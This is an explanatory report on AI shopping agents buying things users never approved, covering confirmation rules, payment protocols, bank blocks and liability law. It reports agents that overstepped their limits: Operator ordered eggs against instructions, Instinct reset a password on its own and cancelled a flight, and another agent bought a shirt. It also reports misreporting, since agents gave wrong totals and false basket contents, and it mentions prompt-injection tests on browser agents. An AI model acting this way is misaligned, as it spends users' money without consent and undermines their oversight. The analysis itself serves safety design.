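Amazon already offers a simple version of the delegation that OpenAI has in mind. Its shopping assistant can automatically buy a product for Prime members when the price reaches a target they have set, according to *Can AI buy things online* by Zinc, a company that promotes software for automated purchasing. Amazon renamed the assistant from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026.

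Here the user has to set up the automatic purchase, so a search is unlikely to be mistaken for an order. Ordinary software then only has to check whether the price is below the user's target. The main risk is that the user no longer wants the item by the time the price drops. Someone might set a target for headphones in March, buy a pair elsewhere in May, and receive a second pair in June.

Buy for Me, another Amazon tool, uses an agent to buy products from certain brands' own websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. The shopper taps a button and confirms the delivery address, charges and payment method before the agent places the order. The agent starts work after the shopper has decided to buy, so it doesn't have to guess whether they want the product.

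Amazon is much less welcoming to other companies' agents. Steele notes that it moved almost immediately to block Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site. Such a block prevents an outside agent from making any purchase, whether or not the user has approved it.

### Instinct's broad authority

Instinct takes nearly the opposite approach. Its terms of service appoint it as the user's agent, with authority to enter into binding agreements and transactions on their behalf, according to *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026). Instinct's privacy notice also warns of unintended payments. Zeeb's article appears on the blog of Vellum, a competitor that the article scores 100 out of 100, so its judgements of Instinct need some caution, though its description of the terms is easier to check.

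A contract that gives an agent broad authority doesn't show that the user wanted a particular order. Someone can accept the terms so that Instinct can book restaurants, and still be surprised when it cancels a flight they had only asked about.

Zeeb also reports that the investor Anish Acharya saw Instinct reset a password on its own to complete a purchase after a website blocked it. Acharya may well have wanted the purchase, so this isn't evidence of an unapproved order, but it does suggest that Instinct won't reliably stop and ask the user when it meets an obstacle such as a login page.

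Many users like Instinct for this persistence. Fintech Brain Food, a newsletter about financial technology, describes how its writer had Instinct book a family lunch at a pub and then moved the booking twice with short voice messages. An extra question each time would have made the service less useful, and a pub booking is easy to change.

The newsletter also describes a stronger safeguard for payments, available to American users who connect Instinct to Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Before Instinct buys something, Link shows the user the merchant and the amount, and the user approves the purchase in Link's app. Link then gives Instinct a card that works once, for that amount. If Fowler had approved $19.68 for eggs this way, a charge of $31.43 would have exceeded what he authorised.

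Link's approval request comes from outside the agent, so Instinct can't answer it by deciding that the user would probably say yes. But users can also give Instinct a card or shop login directly, and purchases made that way don't go through Link.

### The rules side by side

These products change often, so the table gives the date of each rule where known. A rule for "purchases" may depend on the model detecting that a purchase is about to happen.

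| Product and date | What triggers a confirmation | Who or what enforces it | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Any significant action, including an order | The model, through training and instructions | OpenAI announced no switch |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Actions with real consequences, including purchases | Mainly the model | OpenAI announced no switch |
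| Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026 | Every order | Ordinary software, with a button for the user | No |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Every purchase through Wallet | Ordinary software and a biometric or similar check | No, but OpenAI expects to allow advance approval |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | High-risk actions, including purchases | Mainly the model; the user also controls access to sites | Partly, through autonomous mode |
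| Google's Chrome agent, December 2025 | Purchases, payments and some other sensitive actions | AI models, including one that checks proposed actions | Unclear |
| Google's agentic checkout, November 2025 | A price drop, followed by the user's approval of the order | Ordinary software | No |
| Comet, October 2025 | Sensitive actions, including orders | Unclear how far it depends on the model | Unclear |
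| Amazon's automatic buying, 2026 | The user approves a product and price in advance | Ordinary software | The user chooses whether to set it up |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Every order | Ordinary software, with a checkout page for the user | No |
| Instinct with Link, 2026 | Every payment through Link | Link's app | The user can pay another way |
| Instinct without Link, 2026 | No clear public rule; the terms authorise transactions | Mainly the model | Unclear |

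Companies that sell their own checkout tend to use ordinary software to require confirmation, because they control the buy button. Browser agents have to work on millions of other people's pages, so their makers rely on AI to recognise the step that places an order. The difference is as much about technology as about caution. Google uses both approaches, in different products.

### Changes after an incident

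Only a few of these changes are clearly connected to a known failure. OpenAI promised stricter confirmations in direct response to its agent buying eggs for Fowler without his confirmation. Spear Street said it had changed Instinct after early users complained, to prevent certain actions, but it didn't say which actions.

Spear Street handled another complaint more openly. Zeeb reports that some users found Instinct had kept copies of their email after they disconnected their accounts, and that the company added a tool for deleting the data. Users can try this tool in the settings, but nobody outside the company can check a promise that Instinct will no longer do certain unnamed things.

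Perplexity described its confirmation rule two months after Guardio published the watch test. Other researchers had also shown attacks on Comet that summer, so the timing alone doesn't show which of these findings, if any, prompted the rule.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet 21 months after Operator bought eggs with a user's saved card. The wallet would have fixed part of the problem if Operator had used it instead of the card. OpenAI presented it as a secure way for agents to pay and for businesses to accept their payments. The company may have had earlier mistakes in mind, but it had a commercial reason to build a wallet anyway.

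### Has any change been shown to work?

No vendor has published data from real shopping showing that unapproved purchases fell after it changed its rules. OpenAI has come closest by testing the same models with and without a confirmation policy. That test is good evidence that written instructions can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that the February 2025 fixes worked, because they applied to an older model and may not have been written instructions.

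A software gate is easier for outsiders to check. A researcher could ask a Dot to buy a kettle, refuse the approval, and see whether the order goes through anyway. Repeating the test at a shop where the account already has a saved card would be more useful, because it would show whether the agent bypasses the gate when it has another way to pay.

OpenAI could also compare Wallet's records of what users approved with the purchases that followed and the users' original messages. That would identify people who had approved something other than what they asked for. It wouldn't detect a repeat of Fowler's case, because an order charged to a card saved at the shop would leave no record in Wallet.

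## Can the payment system block a purchase the user never approved?

A payment system can block a purchase the user never approved, but only if the agent must prove the user's approval before paying. Ordinary card payments don't require this proof. Two newer sets of rules, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, replace the card number with a more restricted credential, and each would stop some unapproved orders. An agent can bypass both by using a card the customer has saved at a shop.

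To compare these systems, suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs and tells it not to buy anything. The agent picks some eggs and tries to pay for them anyway. The total is $31.43, the same as on Fowler's bill.

### What the bank sees

When a customer pays by card online, the shop sends the card details and the amount through a payment processor and a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the charge doesn't look like fraud. The message doesn't include what the customer asked an agent to do, so the bank approves the $31.43 order.

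The bank could stop the egg purchase by asking the cardholder to approve the payment in its app. But a bank that asks only when a payment looks risky would probably let a small order from the usual grocer go through.

A payment token, unlike a card number, can carry limits. If a payment company issues a token that works only at one seller, for up to $20, until midnight, the company can refuse any charge outside those limits. The limits help only if they match what the user wanted, so it matters who sets them.

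### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built this protocol as an open standard for buying through AI agents, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The document lists a version from April 2026, so the protocol continued after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March.

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* and its companion guide to delegated payments describe a purchase in ChatGPT roughly as follows.

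1. ChatGPT sends the shop the items and delivery address, and the shop replies with its own prices, delivery options and total.
2. The user reviews the order and clicks "Buy".
3. OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, along with an "allowance" that limits their use. This is the delegated payment request.
4. The processor returns a payment token.
5. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it through its usual payment system.

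The allowance has six required fields. For the eggs, they might look like this.

| Field | Value for the egg order |
|---|---|
| Reason | One-time use, the only option |
| Maximum amount | 3143 (in cents) |
| Currency | US dollars |
| Checkout session | This basket |
| Merchant | This grocer |
| Expiry | Half an hour from now |

OpenAI fills in the allowance, and the processor issues a token that works only within it. If the grocer tried to charge $45, or to charge the $31.43 a second time, the token wouldn't cover it.

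The allowance has no field for the user's request or for evidence that the user clicked "Buy". The processor can check the amount, but it has to trust OpenAI that the user approved the purchase. The payment request also includes risk signals, but the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines only one kind, for card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers.

The maximum also comes from the basket. OpenAI's guide gives the checkout total as the value to enter, so if the agent had picked $60 worth of eggs, the maximum would have been $60. The maximum protects the user from a shop that overcharges, but does little to stop an agent from buying something the user didn't want.

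In ChatGPT, the egg order stops at the second step because the user wanted only a price and doesn't click "Buy". The token has no role in stopping the order.

Descope, a company that sells login software, describes another design in which the agent itself creates the token through Stripe, for a specific seller and a limited amount. If the agent has taken "find" to mean "buy", it can request a token for $31.43 at the grocer, and the order goes through unless the developer requires the user's confirmation before the request. The order would also go through if the agent had set the limit at $50, because nobody compares the limit with the user's message.

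### Google's mandates

Unlike the allowance, Google's protocol, AP2, requires the agent to present a mandate before anyone takes payment. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The signature lets a shop or payment company check who approved the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

The first version of Google's payment protocol had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate for the charge. More than 60 companies supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS.

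Google reorganised the mandates in version 0.2, released in April 2026. A Checkout Mandate now covers the items and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a basket that the agent hasn't put together yet, much as the intent mandate did. A closed mandate covers one finished basket, like the old cart mandate.

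AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on a separate screen. Ordinary software without an AI model must run that screen and do all the checking.

### Buying with the user present

If the user is there to approve the purchase, the agent fills a basket, and the grocer signs a record of its contents. The agent then drafts both mandates and sends them to the approval screen, which shows a dozen eggs for $31.43.

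The user wanted only a price, so they decline. The order stops because the agent has neither of the mandates required by the core rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet, must receive a valid Payment Mandate before it releases a payment token, and the grocer must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before it completes the order.

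Because the grocer signs the basket, the approval screen can show the grocer's total instead of the agent's. That would have helped with Operator, which got the total wrong. Both mandates also contain a hash of the basket, a kind of mathematical fingerprint, so an agent can't get approval for eggs and use it to pay for headphones.

### Buying while the user is away

Some purchases make sense only if the agent can act alone. Google's examples are shoes the user wants once the price drops below $100, and concert tickets that may sell out within minutes.

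When an agent will complete a purchase without the user present, it first has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, which signs a pair of open mandates. These can list acceptable items, shops and cards, set a maximum price, and expire on a certain date. When the agent has found a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own digital key and presents them with the open ones.

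The shop then checks the basket against the limits on items and sellers, and the wallet checks the payment against the limits on money. If either finds a limit that its software doesn't recognise, it must treat the check as failed. A shop that is unsure what the user wanted can also ask them to come back and approve the final basket.

In the egg case, the order stops at the wallet if the user has signed nothing or has signed a mandate for eggs with a maximum of $10.

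### When the agent writes the limit

Now suppose the agent misreads the request and drafts an open mandate for a dozen eggs from any of four grocers, at up to $50, valid until midnight. The approval screen shows these terms. The user assumes the agent needs these terms to compare delivered prices, and touches the fingerprint sensor.

The agent fills a basket that comes to $31.43. The grocer checks that the eggs are on the list of acceptable items, the wallet checks that the total is less than $50, and the payment processor checks that the mandates match. The order passes every check, although the user had said not to buy anything.

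AP2 doesn't cover how an agent works out what the user wants, so an agent's misreading of "find" as "buy" can end up in a signed mandate. The user has a good chance of catching the mistake on the approval screen, but nobody later in the process can. Google's documentation says that limits will keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". Here, the limit caps the loss at $50 but doesn't prevent the purchase.

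An old mandate can cause the same problem as the advance approval that OpenAI expects to offer. The agent can attach an unused grocery mandate to a basket of eggs, even if the user has since asked only for a price, because the later message never reaches the shop or the wallet. Google recommends making each mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which would help if developers do it.

Businesses have run into this problem with company cards. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. Financial technology companies are responding with cards that authorize different kinds of spending, from a single transaction to a recurring budget.

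Limits can also fail if programs use different units. AP2's rule for price ranges requires whole numbers of cents, but the accompanying example has a maximum of 100.50. Elsewhere, the documentation uses 20000 as the maximum for a $199 pair of shoes. If one program wrote a $50 limit as 5000 and another read that as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous study of payment standards. It helps shops tell recognised shopping agents from other automated visitors. In the egg case, the grocer would learn that a recognised agent had reached the checkout, but not that the user had told it not to buy.

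Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, an AP2-compatible standard that creates a tamper-proof log. Google announced in April 2026 that AP2 and Verifiable Intent were going to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A FIDO working group will review and develop them further, PYMNTS reported, so the details may change. The log is good evidence of what the user signed, but if the user signed the agent's $50 limit, the log will be evidence that the purchase was authorized.

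The table shows what happens to the eggs under each arrangement.

| How the agent pays | The order stops if | The order passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved at the shop | The agent asks first, or the bank challenges the payment | Neither happens |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, in ChatGPT | The user doesn't click "Buy" | The user clicks "Buy" |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, with a token the agent requests | The developer requires the user's approval first | The agent requests a token for $31.43 or more |
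| AP2, user present | The user declines on the approval screen | The user approves without reading |
| AP2, user absent | No signed mandate covers the eggs and the price | The user signed the agent's $50 limit, or an older mandate still fits |

### Does AP2 only keep a record?

In August 2026, Fortune published Luitel's essay about the shirt an agent bought against instructions. The headline said Google could track an agent's spending but was "no help" with a purchase the user hadn't approved.

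The essay is milder than its headline. Luitel credits AP2 with creating records that can show the limits a user approved, but objects that it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it later. Google's specification also leaves the questions of keeping and retrieving evidence open.

AP2's rules are a good counterargument to the essay's headline. Google published them four months before the essay appeared, and they require the wallet and the shop to check the mandates before a purchase goes through. When everyone follows the rules and the mandate is accurate, AP2 blocks purchases the user never approved.

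The headline is much closer to the truth about the shirt itself. The agent already had access to the shop account through OAuth, a common way of letting one program act in a user's account with another, so the order never had to go through AP2. Stripe also lists OAuth among the features of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so a shop could adopt a careful payment system and still let agents place orders this way.

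Luitel proposes sending a signed rule with the task. The company that runs the agent would keep the user's original words and turn them into limits that other companies' software can enforce. For the shirt, the limits would be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent permission to buy. The user would approve these limits, and the company would sign them. Every company would record the same random reference number for the task, so that investigators could match the records later.

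At checkout, the shop would compare the order with the rule. In the egg case, the rule forbids buying, so the grocer would refuse the order even if the agent is logged in and the account has a saved card. The user would then get a message that their agent tried to buy eggs and the shop blocked it. AP2 has no equivalent protection for a shop's ordinary checkout, where nobody asks for a mandate.

The remedy also has weaknesses. The grocer has to know that an agent is placing the order, and a browser agent that clicks through the customer's own session can look much like the customer. Shops would also have to build a check that mainly turns away sales. And the agent's company could still translate "find" into permission to buy. Luitel answers that investigators could compare the rule with the user's original words, but they would do so only after the eggs had been delivered.

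The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request through to the shop and the payment service. NIST's proposed project on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

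### Banks that say no

Some banks have chosen to keep agents out while these standards develop. In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports their concern that the technology was developing faster than consumer protections and industry standards. The banks were worried mainly about fraud, scams and privacy, which overlap only partly with the problem of a legitimate agent buying something the user didn't want.

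In October, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted outside AI agents from directly accessing customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that giving these agents free access would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk, according to Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*. Within a week, four of the country's biggest banks were blocking agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents could see accounts but couldn't move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

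JPMorgan reportedly blocked some credential-sharing services partly because some AI agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Axios reported this, but Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The report is therefore weak evidence that agents have moved money without permission.

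In November JPMorgan extended its restrictions to shopping. It began blocking purchases by agents that customers had given their credit card numbers, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Gazete Oksijen's *'Satın al' demenize gerek yok* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is cautious because of security and fraud risks, whereas Stripe is trying to help agent shopping spread.

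The great advantage of a block like this is that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But it stops purchases that customers want, and customers can get around it by using another bank's card. Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a single-use virtual card. Merchants complain that this counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. Customers may object too, since 52% of consumers in a PYMNTS survey wanted to choose how to pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase.

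The block might not have stopped the original egg order, even on a JPMorgan card, because Fowler never gave Operator the card number and Operator used a card saved at the shop.

### United's ban on booking

An airline is well placed to enforce a ban on third-party agents, like the one United announced in November 2026, because it controls its booking page. If the ban works, it stops unapproved bookings by these agents, whether they have a card number, a token or a login with a saved card.

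A ban on booking by agents also stops a traveller who has carefully checked a fare and wants an agent to book it. An airline may also have commercial reasons for such a ban, since it can sell seats and baggage more easily to people who visit its own site. United still has to recognise the agents, which is hard when they use an ordinary browser. A ban on booking wouldn't necessarily protect someone like the Instinct user, whose agent reportedly cancelled a flight they had already booked.

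## Would asking before every purchase solve the problem?

Asking before every purchase would let the user refuse unwanted ones, but only if the user reads the question and it describes the purchase accurately. People who get many approval requests often stop reading them, though most of the evidence for this comes from coding, where agents ask far more often than a shopping agent would need to. A reasonable compromise is to skip the question for cheap, routine orders that the user has clearly asked for, and always ask before buying when the request was to "find" or "compare".

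### The case for always asking

Answering one question is much less trouble than dealing with an unwanted order. If an agent asks only at the order step, someone who buys two things a week answers two questions a week. The question also lets the user correct an agent that has taken "find" to mean "buy".

People who try these agents tend to want to approve payments. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that asks for approval before actions it classifies as irreversible. Twelve people used it for an hour on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought it didn't need to ask before adding food to the basket, while four said it should ask before paying.

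In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks they might give an agent, from booking travel to managing money. Respondents often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or made the final decision. Asking for confirmation before each order divides the work in roughly this way, since the agent does the shopping and the user approves the purchase.

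### The case for limits set in advance

Shimizu and colleagues argue that an agent that always asks for confirmation burdens the user with overseeing every transaction. An instruction such as "keep me stocked", one of their examples, is of little use if the agent has to ask every time. They favour "selective autonomy", in which the agent buys some things by itself and asks about others.

Early reviewers of Operator complained that it needed so much attention that it saved them no time. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz got ice cream delivered, but she had to provide payment details, approve the purchase and "monitor it the entire time". Futurism, which summarised her review, asked, "Then what's the point?" A Magentic-UI user said that watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

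These complaints are mostly about having to supervise the agent. Metz had to watch Operator because it was slow and kept getting stuck, and one question before payment would have been a much smaller nuisance. The complaint is fairer for routine orders, because someone who has told an agent to buy the same cat food every month gains little from approving each order.

Asking early can also save time, because a mistake found early leaves less work to redo. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people oversaw a simulated agent that made mistakes in three kinds of task, including managing a shopping cart. Tasks took 13.54% less time when the agent paused for checks along the way than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses. In Fowler's case, the agent could have asked early on whether he wanted to buy the eggs or just know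 the price. Five of the Magentic-UI users wanted more questions like this when a task was vague.

### Do people read what they approve?

People who receive many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts.

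That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Still, even if the result had been much better, most people would have approved the dangerous command.

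Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its approval prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of those users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

The company that makes the agent can also mistake a long run of approvals for growing trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The company might then remove the confirmation step at a point when users are no longer paying attention to what they approve.

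Confirmation prompts have problems outside AI too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research on security warnings, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens when installing software. People also tended to accept consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. But the same research found that a warning's design greatly affects whether it works.

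### How much of this applies to shopping?

The coding figures probably overstate the problem for shopping. Claude Code could ask a programmer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, many about commands that are hard to interpret. "Buy a dozen eggs for $31.43?" is much easier to understand, and the shopper's own money is at stake. The decline after 50 prompts matters little for someone who gets two questions a week.

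In Anthropic's data, users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. An order summary is more like a plan than a permission request, since it describes a result the user can judge. But people may reject plans because they want something changed, so the 39% doesn't prove that they read plans carefully.

Approval requests could still cause fatigue. Checkout pages look much alike, and a person who approves the same groceries every Friday may not notice that the agent has changed the seller. Asking about every item in the basket would make this worse.

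Hossain and colleagues' own experiment is somewhat closer to shopping, because its tasks included business purchasing. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. They approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short, conventional prompt, but 24% when the screen showed the original instruction, the exact action and its consequence. The fuller screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%.

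Each version had only 20 participants, so the exact rates are uncertain. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but about one forbidden request in four still got through on the best screen.

### What would shoppers delegate?

The share of people willing to let an agent buy for them ranges from 9% to 69% across surveys, largely because their questions differ.

In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 9% of respondents would let an agent shop autonomously and complete purchases, and 32% would let it make the final choice within set limits if they made the payment themselves. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap goods such as household supplies.

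According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), a Croud survey found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy "something" for them without approving the individual transaction. Someone willing to let AI buy only toilet paper could answer yes and still reject an agent that shops autonomously.

People distinguish more clearly between searching and paying. In research by Visa (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than 40% would let one access their payment credentials. Operator made a similar move from searching to paying when it bought the eggs.

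Price seems to have only a small effect on whether people would let an agent buy for them. Russell reports in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* that 39% of Americans trust agents with everyday purchases and 34% are comfortable with them buying larger items. The option to return a purchase also matters. In a survey covered by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend within a $250 budget if they could return the purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that option.

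These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently after an agent has bought the right thing ten times in a row. But the answers give little support for letting agents buy without approval by default.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong order, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the interruption:

ask if p × L > c

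Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want this order, L is their loss from a wrong order, and c is the burden of being asked. Zhou and colleagues credit Horvitz with an earlier model of this type, based on the expected value of a single automated action.

Suppose an interruption costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents, counting half a minute of attention and some annoyance. All the numbers in this table are invented.

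| Order | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 of dishwasher tablets, under a standing instruction to reorder | 1% | $8 | $0.08 | No |
| $31 of eggs, after a request to "find" the cheapest | 60% | $31 | $18.60 | Yes |
| $400 non-refundable flight that the user told the agent to book | 3% | $400 | $12.00 | Yes |

The flight costs about 13 times as much as the eggs, but its expected loss is lower because the user clearly asked for it.

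Even at the same price, a different request can change whether the agent should ask. If the user had said "order a dozen eggs, up to $35", the chance of a wrong order might be 1% and the expected loss 31 cents, so the agent could go ahead. If the user had only asked what the $8 tablets cost, the chance might be 60% and the expected loss $4.80, so the agent should ask.

The price at which asking becomes worthwhile depends on the chance of error. It is $50 when the chance is 1% and 83 cents when it is 60%. A $50 spending limit would therefore suit clear orders but be about 60 times too high when the user says "find". Price matters more when the request is clear. Even with a 1% chance of error, buying the flight has an expected loss of $4, so the agent should still ask.

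The rule assumes that the user will catch every mistake. If users catch only three-quarters of them, roughly the rate on Hossain and colleagues' best screen, asking about the eggs is still well worth doing, but it saves about $14 instead of $18.60. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that each needless question makes the user less likely to read the next.

The rule's greatest weakness is that it depends on an estimate of p. An agent that has misread "find" as "buy" will estimate the chance of a wrong order at 1%, calculate an expected loss of 31 cents, and buy the eggs. The rule then fails in the case it was meant to catch. A safer design would assume a high chance of error unless the user has explicitly told the agent to buy, and would not let the agent lower that estimate by itself.

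People also differ in how much they want to be asked. In a study by Shimizu and colleagues, 15 people played the shopper and judged cases that varied in product information, return policy, price and urgency. They most often said the agent should confirm first, but they disagreed about individual cases. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. The patterns it learned for clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so an agent that can predict when someone wants to be asked about clothes may still need to ask before booking a hotel room.

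### What a confirmation should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without any context, because they leave the user essentially guessing. For a purchase, the user needs to see at least four things:

- the exact item, including its size, quantity or dates
- the seller, with its web address
- the full total, including delivery, fees, tax and any tip
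- whether the user can cancel or return the order, by when and at what cost

It would also help if the confirmation screen quoted the user's request, as Hossain and colleagues' screen does. If Fowler had seen "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" above an order for $31.43, including $18.24 for delivery and other extras, he would have had good reason to stop, because he had only asked the agent to find eggs and the total was high.

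A careful user can still approve the wrong order if the agent reports false details, as Operator did with the total for the eggs. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's reported actions and its actual ones. In one travel task, the agent's list of actions showed a start date of 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July, so a traveller who checked only the list would have approved the wrong start date.

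Something similar happened with the pizza order described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which appears to cover the same sessions as the Magentic-UI study. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant read and believed it, but the basket held only two. In a later test with 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy confirmation screen could have the same effect.

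The item and total should therefore come from the shop's checkout, without the agent rewriting them. If either changes after the user approves, the software should ask again.

Asking for confirmation doesn't solve the problem of a fake shop like the one in Guardio's test, because its checkout can show the correct total for a watch that will never arrive. A good imitation may even have a plausible web address. An independent party, such as the payment company, would have to check the seller before the user is asked to confirm.

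## Who pays for an order the user did not approve?

In the United States, a user may have to pay for an order they never approved. The card rules depend on whether the agent had authority to buy, and a bank can argue that the user gave it that authority by sharing the login. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a user can often return the goods within 14 days without arguing about authority, though this right doesn't cover fresh eggs or flights. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided such a case.

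Suppose a woman gives her agent the login for a grocery site that has her card on file, and asks only how much a dozen eggs would cost delivered. The agent orders the eggs, and she finds a charge of $31.43, much as Fowler did.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits what American cardholders owe for unauthorised charges. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines a charge as unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

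Under US law, a payment is unauthorized if another person made it without the customer's authority and the customer got no benefit from it. This definition is hard to apply to an AI agent, which isn't a person in law. If an agent orders eggs without a woman's approval, her bank could treat the agent as her own tool and the order as hers. If she eats the eggs, she has probably lost the claim, because she benefited from the order.

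Her liability is generally limited to $50 or the value of the goods, whichever is less, which wouldn't help with a $31.43 order. But under the official commentary, a cardholder owes nothing for an internet order that someone placed without authority, using only the details printed on the card. An order with a saved card seems to fit, although the commentary doesn't mention saved cards. So the woman probably owes either nothing or the full amount, as she would for an $8,000 order.

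The bank's best argument comes from another part of the commentary. If a cardholder gives a card to a family member or coworker who then "exceeds the authority given", the cardholder must pay, unless the cardholder had already told the card company that this person could no longer use the card.

The comment covers only a cardholder who both hands over the card and "grants authority to make credit transactions". The woman at most handed over the card. The comment fits an unchecked purchase, such as the overpriced cat food, much better, because that user did ask for an order.

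A bank that wants to hold her liable has to investigate first. It may look at what she usually buys, where she normally shops and where the goods went. These checks are good at catching thieves, but an order of eggs from her usual grocer, delivered to her home, would pass all of them. The bank may also ask what authority the agent had, and her best evidence is the message in which she asked only for a price. The bank can also choose not to charge her, which may be cheaper than investigating a $31.43 order.

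If she is at home when the eggs arrive, she can refuse the delivery. Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, if they write to the card company within 60 days of the statement. Refusing the eggs would help her make that claim.

### Debit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer (eCFR) is based only on actual authority, so it doesn't matter what the grocer believed. That is better for the woman than the credit card rule.

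But the definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The CFPB says an access device can be a card, a code or any "other means of access" to the account that the consumer can use to start a transfer.

The woman and her bank could disagree about whether a grocery login counts as an access device. She can argue that she gave the agent no card, PIN or bank password. The bank can reply that the login does count, because it let the agent spend money from her account. Her position would be much weaker if she had typed her debit card number into the agent.

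A bank can't use a customer's carelessness to make her pay more. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example that even writing the PIN on the card doesn't increase what a customer owes. So arguing that it was foolish to trust an AI agent wouldn't be enough for the bank to charge her more.

| | Credit card | Debit card |
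|---|---|---|
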